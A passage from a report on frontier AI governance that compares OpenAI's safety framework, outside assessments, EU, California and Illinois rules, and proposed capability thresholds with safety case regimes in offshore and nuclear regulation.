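These could be the lower claims in a structured argument, and outsiders will check them using unreleased models and training data. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. The assessors can therefore embarrass OpenAI, but the published terms do not give them the power to stop a model. Mowshowitz also points out that their access is less than the employee-level access Altman had promised.

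### What the law requires

Developers' published frameworks began as voluntary commitments. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve developers with such frameworks, which describe how a company will keep its risks acceptable. Some now also serve a legal purpose. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the requirements of California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

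OpenAI's framework covers risks such as a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The company compares test results with tiers of dangerous capability and makes what it calls a holistic judgement. If it decides that the remaining risk is acceptable, it writes down why, including foreseeable conditions in which the justification might stop holding, which is close to the demonstration in an offshore safety case.

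Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself, fine developers, and require them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Neither a safety argument notation nor a voluntary framework gives a regulator such powers. But unlike an offshore operator, a developer can release a model before the regulator has accepted its justification.

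Illinois takes a different approach in SB 315, which requires audits from 2028. Britain, where both traditions developed, has not applied its own model to AI. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI wrote that it was not seeking to impose requirements on developers, and that it hoped best practice would later inform technical standards.

The arrangements in EU law and US state law, and the clearest voluntary examples, were as follows in December 2026. The entry on revision relies on a secondary report, Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*.

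| Feature | In law | In voluntary practice |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | EU and California rules require developers to assess and manage severe risks | Not applicable |
| Prior permission | The EU and California do not require a regulator's approval before release | OpenAI requires an internal safety review before each stage |
| Power to refuse | The European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model after release | OpenAI's guidelines give several senior managers a veto over training |
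| Inspection | The Commission can demand documents and evaluate models | OpenAI gives outside assessors access to some models, code and data |
| Independent review | Illinois's audits begin in 2028 | Four organisations are assessing OpenAI's models and safeguards |
| Revision | Under EU rules, OpenAI reconsiders its reports on its most capable models at least every six months | OpenAI expects to revise its training guidelines |
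| Explicit argument | The EU code asks for a justification but not a structured argument | OpenAI treats a full safety case as a goal |
| Notation | None required | Researchers use GSN and CAE in proposals and templates |

AI governance has taken some powers from safety case regimes and some ideas from structured safety arguments, but has not yet combined them as British nuclear practice does. Most importantly, it lacks an outside body that developers must satisfy before the dangerous activity begins.

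### Proposals for stronger powers

OpenAI has publicly asked for binding rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, called on Congress to pass mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do, and promised to support state laws in the meantime. This does not commit OpenAI to accepting any particular regulator's veto.

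A later proposal by Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, comes closer to a safety case regime. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to cross a set capability threshold. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, notes that the two men left open how anyone would enforce the thresholds and what governments would do. Without those details, it is unclear who would judge the proof or what would happen if it failed.

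The thresholds would be hard to enforce. OpenAI favours basing them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist accepts that the scores are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture improvements from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. The figures OpenAI has published come from its internal code, and outsiders cannot verify them. An AI regulator might therefore have to rely on the developer to learn that a safety case was due, whereas an offshore inspector can see whether a platform is producing oil.

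Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to create a standards body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027. It could write common rules for safety cases and check whether members follow them. To stop a company that rejected its findings, it would need either a contract the company could not easily leave or a government willing to enforce its decisions.
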